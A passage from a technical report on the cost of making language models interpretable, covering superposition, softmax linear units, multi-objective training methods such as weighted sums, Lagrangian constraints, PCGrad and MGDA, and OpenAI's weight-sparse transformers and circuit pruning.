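But the number of helpful connections was still very large. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Even after the team excluded those whose effect could be due to chance, tens of percent remained, which means tens of millions of helpful connections in a network with 2.9 million parameters. The team estimated that just 2.43% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million connections. When they kept only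 1%, roughly as many as the original network has parameters, performance dropped sharply.

This supports the idea that a small network approximates a much larger one, and that writing out its connections separately takes far more space. How much more depends on the features researchers use to describe the network. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would need fewer connections. Some of their transcoder's features also still mix several meanings.

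### The softmax linear unit

A few months before the toy models, the Anthropic group had tried to reduce superposition in full language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GeLU, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), and it treats each neuron separately. They replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

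Softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Multiplying each neuron's value by its softmax output within a layer preserves strong values and suppresses weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that has its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), has each value cut to a quarter. Training is therefore pushed towards putting each feature in its own neuron.

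With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Adding an extra layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed the penalty. Across the range of sizes, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the models then matched the loss of ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. In most cases the difference in loss was within about 0.01 nats. Test scores were similar overall, though the new models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

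To measure interpretability, members of the team read passages that a neuron responded to strongly. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

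The team also found signs that superposition had returned through the layer normalisation. This step rescales all the activations together, so it can enlarge features that SoLU has just shrunk. It also cancels the division inside softmax, so the network's final output is the same as if each neuron computed x · exp(x), without any competition between neurons.

One member of the team examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron and was not blinded. The team nevertheless suspected that many features essential for a low loss were represented by small activations, where they were harder to study than in an ordinary model.

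Elhage and colleagues also later became more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active but several when weakly active, and their evaluators mostly saw the strong responses.

### Whether equal loss is suspicious

There is a general reason to distrust results like the 35% to 60% improvement at equal loss. Ordinary training strongly pushes a network to use its neurons well, so if each neuron represents several features, those features presumably help lower the loss. A network of the same size with one feature per neuron would have to leave some of them out, and its loss should be higher. If the loss hasn't changed, the extra features have probably moved to a part of the network that the measure of interpretability doesn't cover.

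The SoLU experiment fits this argument well. The loss got worse when the team suppressed superposition and recovered when the normalisation allowed superposition again. But the team originally added the normalisation because they thought it might make training easier, and it may have done that too. Elhage and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial.

The argument also assumes that ordinary networks mix features because they lack room to keep them apart. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes research suggesting that neurons can end up with several meanings by accident, even when the network has enough room. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that mixed neurons are not enough to prove superposition.

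*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes how features can be at right angles to each other, and so not interfere, without lining up with individual neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for instance, one feature might point along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. Lining the features up with the neurons would make the network easier to interpret without losing either feature.

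An unchanged loss is therefore a good reason to look for hidden features, but it doesn't prove they exist. Researchers should check the coverage of the readable neurons, including when the neurons are only weakly active.

### How far extra width can help

The argument that explainable representations reduce performance is strongest when the number of neurons is fixed. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues estimate that a network with superposition performs about as well as a much larger one without it. They add that the real limit is computation, not the number of neurons. In most networks computation increases with the number of neurons, though it doesn't have to.

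Elhage and colleagues give the example of the mixture of experts, an architecture that divides neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token. Neurons for German text, for instance, needn't run on French text. If a network needed computation only for its active neurons, it could split a mixed neuron into several single-meaning ones without using more computation, and superposition would probably lose its advantage. Elhage and colleagues consider this extreme case too optimistic, but it shows why a network that performs worse per neuron need not perform worse per unit of computation.

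A mathematical result by Adler and Shavit, which *Spectral Superposition* summarises, supports this. For a broad class of tasks, a network that computes k outputs in superposition needs at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons and k log k parameters. For a million outputs, ignoring constants, that is a few thousand neurons but more than ten million parameters. Superposition may therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons, but for these tasks it can't reduce the number of parameters below roughly the number of outputs. A wide network with few connections per neuron might avoid much of the overlap without needing many more parameters, which is part of the appeal of weight-sparse transformers.

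Experiments give some support to this idea. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduced interference and improved task performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes toy models in which adding neurons to each layer reduced the mixing of features but required more computation. It also cites two studies with conflicting results on whether single-meaning neurons are associated with better or worse performance.

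Extra width could still be a slow way to recover the lost performance. A network without overlap improves by adding rarer and rarer features, so each one lowers the loss by less. For this reason, halving the loss takes 32 times the width in Liu and colleagues' calculation for α = 1.2. Language may also have no natural limit on the number of useful features, since a model can nearly always draw a slightly finer distinction. In that case, adding neurons might narrow the gap without ever closing it.

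These are reasons to expect a readable network to perform worse at a given width, and perhaps to need much more computation to catch up. They don't prove that a gap remains at every size. The 32-fold figure assumes that a network can only keep a feature separate or drop it, and that developers add width without changing the architecture. In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found some sharp transitions between networks with superposition and networks without it, so they think it may be possible to eliminate superposition completely. They are less sure that anyone can do so in a model that still performs well.

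## Training on two objectives at once

A developer who wants both a low loss and an explainable network has to build both aims into the training procedure. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the gradient. In the formulas below, θ is the network's weights, L(θ) is its loss, and U(θ) is a measure of how hard the network is to explain, such as the size of its circuits. Lower values of L and U are better.

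### Weighted sums

A weighted sum is L(θ) + c · U(θ), where the developer fixes the coefficient c in advance. Each step is then

θ ← θ − η (∇L + c ∇U)

where ∇ means "the gradient of" and η is the step size. If c is positive and training finds the lowest possible sum, the resulting model must be on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum.

But a model can be on the front without minimising any weighted sum. Suppose only three models are attainable, with performance and explainability losses of (0, 1) for A, (0.6, 0.6) for B and (1, 0) for C. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. If performance gets weight w and explainability gets 1 − w, the weighted sum is 1 − w for A, w for C and always 0.6 for B. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so A or C always has a lower sum than B, and a developer who minimised the sum for every possible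 weight would never find the compromise, B.

No choice of weights selects B because it lies above the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can't reach points in a dent like this. If both objectives are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), the front has no dents, and each point on it can be reached with some choice of weights. But neural network objectives are generally not convex.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a continuous example. The task is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) below a limit, for angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the coefficient on sin(x) is below 1, minimizing the weighted sum gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. Any coefficient above 1 gives 0 degrees, which satisfies the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. No coefficient gives an angle in between. They add that a developer can't easily check beforehand whether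 a trade-off curve has this shape, since that requires already knowing the curve.

As one remedy, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing between two models at random for each input. Choosing A and C equally often gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), both lower than B's. This works for prediction losses, where only the average matters. It is less attractive for explainability, because half of the outputs would come from the opaque model.

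### Limits and multipliers

Instead of weighting explainability, a developer can set a limit ε on it:

minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε

In the three-model example, a limit of 0.6 on the second cost rules out A. B is then the best choice because its performance cost is lower than C's. As Ramirez and colleagues note, varying the limit can reach every point on the front, including those in dents.

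Ordinary gradient descent ignores limits, so the Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose coefficient, the multiplier λ, changes during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ (U(θ) − ε))

θ ← θ − η (∇L + λ ∇U)

The second line is the weighted-sum update with λ in place of c. Suppose the limit is 0.6, λ is 1 and its step size η₂ is 0.5. If U is 0.8, it is above the limit and λ rises to 1.1. If U then drops to 0.5, λ falls to 1.05, which gives the loss slightly more relative weight in training.

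The main practical advantage of constraints is that the developer specifies the result instead of guessing which coefficient will produce it. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which at least half of a network's weights had to be zero. A systematic search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also argue that limits make developers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a model meets a published limit, whereas a developer can relax a requirement by lowering a coefficient and it will look like routine tuning. They recommend limits for requirements that are not negotiable, and accept that weighted sums may be better for softer preferences.

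Training with adjustable multipliers can oscillate or overshoot. In the three-model example, A has the lowest penalised cost when λ is below 1, and C has the lowest when λ is above 1. A method that fully minimised the cost at each value of λ would jump back and forth between them. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) warns of such oscillations. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports that the simple update overshoots, producing networks with more zeros than the developer asked for. A controller that also responds to how fast the violation is changing avoided this. Ramirez and colleagues needed strong damping from a controller of this type to solve the cosine problem.

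*ConSA* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with a target for how sparse the model's attention should be. The training objective is

L + λ (ρ̂ − ρ) + φ (ρ̂ − ρ)²

where ρ is the target sparsity and ρ̂ the actual one. Gradient descent adjusts the model, while λ and φ move in the opposite direction, to raise the penalty. The sparsity depends on a set of on-off switches, which have no useful gradient. The method therefore trains a probability for each switch and uses the expected sparsity in the penalty. The probabilities approach 0 or 1 during training, and at the end the developer fixes every switch as on or off. This shows how to train a language model towards a target for its structure, though sparse attention alone doesn't make a model explainable.

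A hard constraint removes the need for a penalty altogether. One way to impose it is to correct the weights after every step:

θ ← P(θ − η ∇L)

Here P is a projection, which moves the weights to the nearest setting that satisfies the constraint. If a network may have only two non-zero weights and a step produces (0.9, −0.1, 0.4), the projection gives (0.9, 0, 0.4). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use this kind of constraint to limit the number of non-zero weights. In Steerling-8B, every logit must be an exact sum of contributions, but this doesn't require a projection because the architecture can't compute logits any other way. Both approaches work only for properties that a developer can define exactly in terms of the network's structure, and nobody knows how to project a network to the nearest one that people understand.

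### When gradients conflict

Weighted sums and multipliers both add up gradients, and two gradients may partly cancel. Researchers measure this by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A negative cosine means that the gradients conflict, so a small step that follows only one of them makes the other objective worse. For example, suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the loss is g₁ = (1, 0), and the gradient of the explainability cost is g₂ = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5 and their lengths are 1 and 1.12, so the cosine is about −0.45.

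PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (0.8, 0.4)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (0, 1)

The step is then θ ← θ − η (g₁′ + g₂′). If the cosine isn't negative, PCGrad leaves both gradients as they are.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

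minimise ‖α g₁ + (1 − α) g₂‖² over α between 0 and 1

θ ← θ − η (α g₁ + (1 − α) g₂)

In the example, α is about 0.54 and the average is about (0.31, 0.46). A small step against this average lowers both objectives at the same rate. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) gives a method for finding the average in large networks, with an exact solution for two objectives. When the shortest average has length zero, no direction improves both objectives to first order, and MGDA stops. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) calls such a point Pareto stationary.

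Neither method was necessary in this example, though, because a small step against the plain sum of the gradients, (0.5, 1), lowers both objectives despite the conflict. Yu and colleagues say that conflict is not harmful on its own, but they expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. If g₁ were (10, 0), the cosine would be the same, but the plain sum would be (9.5, 1), and a small step against it would make the network harder to explain. PCGrad's sum would be (8, 5), and a small step against that would still improve both objectives.

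A negative cosine between the gradients of two objectives means that they conflict at the network's current weights, but a model that does well on both may still exist. Suppose a network with weights x and y has the losses (x + 2y)² and (2x + y)². At x = 1 and y = −1, both losses are 1, the gradients are (−2, −4) and (4, 2), and their cosine is −0.8. But both losses are zero at x = 0 and y = 0, so this problem has no trade-off.

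At a point on a smooth front, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, unless one of them is zero. The gradients can also be opposite when a much better network exists but no sequence of small improvements leads to it, so they don't prove that a network is on the front. *Beyond Compromise* (2026), a paper on training language models on several human preferences, therefore lets some objectives get worse for a while so that all of them may improve later. A poor model can often improve in every respect before it reaches the front, so a positive cosine between the gradients early in training doesn't rule out a trade-off.

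Gradient methods also give the developer little control over the final compromise between objectives. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), MGDA can end up anywhere on the Pareto front and often learns much more slowly than other methods.

### Do the specialised methods help?

Two groups tested these methods in 2022 and found no benefit over weighted sums. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared them with the unweighted sum of the losses on tasks including handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. They trained the sum with standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly switching off neurons, and used the same techniques with the specialised methods where they helped. No specialised method consistently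 beat the unweighted sum.

The specialised methods were often far slower, because most compute a separate gradient for each objective. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on the photographs. On 50 robot tasks, a run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. The slowdown should be much smaller with two objectives.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised methods looked better in earlier papers because they reduce overfitting. MGDA, one of these methods, can stop at any Pareto stationary point, including points where the sum of the losses could still fall, so it fits the training data less closely. Ordinary techniques for reducing overfitting have the same effect and take less computation. Kurin and colleagues present this as a partial explanation and don't rule out settings where minimising the plain sum works less well.

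Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, ran an experiment closer to language modelling. They trained transformers to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing the weights in a weighted sum. The models formed a trade-off front between the two languages. PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialised methods produced models on this front but none beyond it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned to the two languages hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like a weighted sum with fixed weights.

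When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far fewer examples, the training losses still showed a clear trade-off. On new text the trade-off disappeared, and one choice of weights gave the best results for both languages. A trade-off between training losses may therefore reflect overfitting.

They also found that the extra computation MGDA requires is better used to train a deeper model. MGDA cut the training speed of the standard model from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better than the standard model at every balance between the languages.

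Hu and colleagues replied with a theoretical argument for specialised methods. They studied linear networks in which several prediction tasks share a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are tasks. The attainable results form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet. Weighted sums can't reach such a solution, for the same reason they missed B.

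They demonstrated this by using a network with a single hidden neuron to predict the torques of three robot arms. With 100,000 random choices of weights, the solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two of the tasks. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

For a single hidden neuron, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because flipping one sign reverses their only correlation, so in this setting weighted sums can miss part of the front only when there are at least three tasks. A developer with one performance score and one explainability score has only two objectives, but the theorem offers little reassurance because explainability is not a prediction task and language models aren't linear.

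The same caution applies to their result about larger networks. If the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are tasks, one network can be best at every task, and the front shrinks to a single point. More neurons let a network fit more tasks but don't necessarily make it easier to explain.

These studies are compatible. Hu and colleagues don't dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, which they call highly valuable, but they think no theory explains why weighted sums work so well in deep networks. A weighted sum is a reasonable starting point for a developer with enough computation to try several weights. *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good weights with little computation as a major open problem.

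### Language models with several rewards

More recent experiments with language models are less favourable to fixed weights. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models to solve problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They compared nine existing methods, including fixed weights, the Lagrangian method and MGDA.

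On a mathematics test, eight of the nine methods made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn at all. With the same training procedure, seven of the methods made Qwen3-1.7B's answers shorter, clearer and more accurate, and only fixed weights made them less accurate. Accuracy fell in all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

This is consistent with Xin and colleagues, who claim only that the best of many weightings matches the specialised methods. But it shows that a method's success can depend heavily on the model. A low cosine between gradients also isn't the only warning sign, since Lu and Jiang found that objectives got worse without strong gradient conflict.

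They explain the losses in accuracy with a formula. If s is the combined score of an answer and r its score on one objective, a small training step changes the average of r by approximately

η · Cov(r, s)

An objective's covariance with the combined score is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a model writes long, correct answers half the time and short, wrong ones the other half. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and conciseness 0.6. The long answers score 0.4 and the short ones 0.6, so the covariance of accuracy with the combined score is −0.05, and training makes the model less accurate. The two objectives are compatible, since a short, correct answer would score 1, but training can't reward such an answer if the model never writes one.

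Lu and Jiang use this formula in a method that raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On the mathematics test, final accuracy was 0.435 with this method and 0.358 with fixed weights. Accuracy still dropped by 0.101 from its peak during training, compared with 0.149 with fixed weights.

Their results apply fairly directly to training models to write readable reasoning, because clarity and conciseness are properties of the text. They apply less well to sparse circuits or named concepts, because the formula requires a separate score for each answer and the size of a circuit is a property of the network.

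*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how, with fixed weights, easier objectives can stop improving early in training but continue to take up learning capacity. This could happen with an explainability term that is much easier to satisfy than the prediction loss, which is a reason to check both scores throughout training.

*PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients rarely conflict when large language models train on several tasks, and are mostly aligned or close to perpendicular. But those objectives all reward good predictions, so they may have more in common with each other than with an explainability penalty. Researchers would have to measure the gradient cosine for each explainability penalty separately.

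### Scores without a usable gradient

The gradient-based methods all require calculating an explainability score and its gradient at every training step, which is often impossible. Anthropic's evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron in the softmax linear unit experiment, and a training run has far too many steps for people to score the model at each one. Other scores are noisy because they depend on a small sample of neurons or texts. Noise is a particular problem for MGDA, which may fail to converge when its gradients come from samples of data, according to work described in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024).

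Counts, such as the number of non-zero weights, have no useful gradient. Changing a weight from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves that number the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers can replace the count with a smooth proxy, as *ConSA* does, but training may then improve the proxy without improving explainability.

They can also search without gradients. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, did this with three explainability scores for models of tabular data:

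- the share of the available variables that the model uses
- the share of all pairs of variables that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other
- the share of variables with a non-monotone effect, meaning that raising the variable sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it

Suppose a data set has ten variables. A model uses four of them, one of the 45 possible pairs interacts, and one variable has a non-monotone effect. The model's scores are then 4/10, 1/45 and 1/10, where lower is better. Indirect links also count as interactions, so if income interacts with age and age with debt, income and debt count as an interacting pair too.

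None of these scores has a useful gradient, so the team used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 configurations, each of which specifies which variables a model may use, which may interact, which must have a monotone effect, and the usual training settings. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It combines and randomly changes good configurations to make new ones.
2. It trains models with the new configurations and measures their accuracy and the three scores.
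3. It keeps the configurations that no other dominates, or that come close, and favours those that differ from the rest.

A single search produces a whole set of compromises, with no weights to choose. Schneider and colleagues applied the algorithm to boosted trees on 20 classification tasks and compared the results with four other types of model. They repeated each search ten times and gave each method eight hours on one processor. On average, the search found a model that dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each variable and some pairs) in 46%, ordinary boosted trees in 40%, and a sparse linear model in 30%. The four competitors together never dominated the whole set of compromises the search found.

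Dominance across accuracy and all three scores is a demanding test, but the competing models were tuned only for accuracy. The team also counted every variable in ordinary boosted trees as non-monotone, because their training did not guarantee monotonicity. The comparison therefore shows that including these scores in the search improves them, often without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that people would find the models easier to understand. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low scores can still be complex.

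A search like this is practical for small tables because training each model takes little compute. With large language models, evaluating 100 configurations would take 100 training runs. A developer could still run the search on small models, or use it to choose a few settings, such as the network's width and the number of non-zero weights, and then train one large model with gradient descent.

### What "co-equal" can mean

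When a developer gives performance and explainability equal weights to make them equally important, the result depends on the units. The table shows the equally weighted sum of loss and explanation size for the three undominated models from the invented example at the beginning of this report. Only the unit for connections changes across the table.

| Model | Sum with single connections | Sum with thousands of connections | Sum with millions of connections |
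|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 nats, 900 connections | 902 | 2.9 | **2.0009** |
| 2.3 nats, 300 connections | 302.3 | **2.6** | 2.3003 |
| 3.5 nats, 20 connections | **23.5** | 3.52 | 3.50002 |

With equal weights, the selected model is the one with the lowest sum, shown in bold. It is a different model in each column, even though every column compares the same models.

Rescaling each cost to run from 0 for the best model to 1 for the worst removes the units. The totals are then 1 for the first model, 0.52 for the second and 1 for the third, so the second is best. But the result now depends on which other models are compared. Adding a model with a loss of 1.95 nats and 20,000 connections stretches the scale for connections so much that the first model has the lowest total instead.

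Co-equal could also mean that both objectives have the same influence on each training step. MGDA lowers both at the same rate, but this rate again depends on the units of the objectives. Kurin and colleagues describe another method, impartial multi-task learning, whose steps make the same angle with every gradient, and changing the units doesn't affect these angles. Equal influence on each step still doesn't guarantee a balanced model at the end.

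Another option is to set a minimum standard for each goal in its own units. If the loss must be at most 2.4 nats and the explanation at most 350 connections, only the middle model qualifies. A model that fails one standard is rejected however well it does on the other, so nobody has to decide how many connections a nat is worth. However, the standards may be incompatible. For example, no model in the table has a loss below 2.1 nats and fewer than 350 connections.

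A developer can also treat the goals as co-equal by reporting the whole Pareto front and letting users choose a point on it. The weight given to each goal can change which training method performs better. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiment, MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the evaluation but lost to it when the two languages counted equally.

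## Making the network sparse

A program can easily count the non-zero weights in a network, so it can limit their number exactly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models under such a limit. They reasoned that training would be less likely to spread one concept over many neurons if each neuron could connect to only a few parts of the network. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in ordinary models. Ordinary models are called dense because nearly all their weights are non-zero.

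### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and read up to 256 tokens at a time. The team trained them on Python code written by larger language models. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser updates the weights as usual.
2. In each matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

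Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers this fraction, usually reaching the target halfway through.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still calculates its gradient. Suppose a small matrix may keep only one nonzero weight. If an update lowers that weight from 0.20 to 0.15 and raises another from 0 to 0.18, the program keeps the second and sets the first to zero.

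The team also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero. They exempted one component from the limit on weights, a full table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### From a network to a score

To measure explainability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the code earlier defined the variable as a set or a string. In a third, it closes a list with one bracket or two.

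For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes.

Their pruning algorithm deletes a node by fixing its activation at the average over the training data, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Each node has an on-off switch, and the algorithm trains the switches to minimise

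task loss + k · (number of nodes kept)

where k is a fixed coefficient. A switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit's loss on the task is 0.15 nats, which is what a model would get by giving the correct answer a probability of 86% every time. The results depend heavily on the pruning settings, so the team ran the algorithm 256 times for each combination of model and task.

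The final score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, which gives one very large circuit less influence than an ordinary average would. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks, which appeared at the beginning of this report, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons are in the first MLP layer. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. The other encodes the kind and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

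The attention head can find the opening mark because it gives each earlier token a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into shares of attention. Suppose the opening mark has a score of 6 and nine other tokens have a score of 0. The opening mark gets about 98% of the attention. If its type signal is +1 and the other tokens' signals are 0, the head copies +0.98 to the end of the string, and the model closes it with a double mark.

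The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges in total, including the nine that the circuit uses. This makes Gao and colleagues optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

They are less optimistic about the circuit that counts brackets. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far. A second head treats the list as nested if the average is high and flat if it is low. The circuit's main components have 283 edges, and they left out other components with another 1,217 edges.

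The explanation nevertheless predicts when the model will fail. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the average falls to 0.05, and the explanation predicts that the model will wrongly close it with one.

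The team found that the full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. An explanation that predicts new errors in the full model has stronger support than one that only reproduces the answers it was fitted to.

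These are some of the clearest cases. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

At equal prediction loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. If two neurons in a dense model both read from the same five channels of the residual stream, those seven nodes have ten edges. In a sparse model most of those weights are zero, so the same nodes might have only three or four edges. A 16-fold reduction in edges therefore doesn't mean that a person has 16 times fewer components to understand.

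Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but the loss worse, while widening the network with the same number of non-zero weights improved both. A wider network has more places to put those weights, so it can express everything the narrower one can, and each neuron has fewer connections.

Gao and colleagues found that training on more data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

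Sparser weights can make a circuit smaller while making its parts harder to describe. As another measure of explainability, the team tested whether they could replace each node's range of activations with just two values, which would make the node easier to describe as on or off. At a fixed network size, this tended to work better with more non-zero weights, although the results were noisy.

### Where the extra computation goes

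The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which Gao and colleagues attribute to current hardware, their training method and a physical limit on chips. They don't estimate how much each contributes.

Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so a program can either use the fast units and mostly multiply by zero, or skip the zeros on the slower units.

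The team found that skipping zeros was faster than computing with all the weights only when fewer than 1% of them were non-zero. If the two methods are equally fast at 1%, skipping zeros should be roughly ten times as fast at 0.1%. Better software could therefore reduce the time it takes to run the sparsest models. A format in which two of every four weights are zero can at most double the speed.

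Training is harder to speed up because much of it remains dense. Calculating the gradient of the weights means multiplying two dense matrices, even if the program keeps only one weight in 1,000. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and the network starts dense. Many neurons stop being useful during training, which wastes more computation. The team believes these problems can be solved, but chose to run experiments quickly rather than rebuild its software around sparse operations.

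Even a chip designed for sparse models would face the physical limit. It would need wiring that can carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that chips can never multiply the matrices of networks with scattered zeros as efficiently as those of dense networks.

The physical limit is a good reason to expect some lasting disadvantage, but it doesn't establish how large the gap would be, so a factor of 100 may be avoidable. The limit applies to the speed of each operation, while total running time also depends on the number of operations. A sparse network needs far fewer useful multiplications than a dense one of the same width.

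One way to avoid the drawback of sparsity is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. The training encourages the two models to be interchangeable, so that a computation can start in one and finish in the other.

They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. When they changed the corresponding signal in the sparse model and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Similarly changing a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. This approach would leave the dense model's performance intact, but two edits to a four-layer model are only preliminary evidence that it works.

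### Circuits that the full model may not use

Gao and colleagues first tested their circuits by deleting everything outside them, and the model could still do the task. They also deleted only the circuit, which severely damaged its performance. Neither test shows that each node does the same job in the full model as in the isolated circuit.

A replication from February 2026 tested small models trained on simple English stories on three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. It measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, which avoids the advantage sparse weights have when edges are counted. On two tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models did.

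The pruning algorithm could also find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. When the task was changed so that the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, about 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. (Other researchers had already found that masking parts of a network with random weights can produce good performance.)

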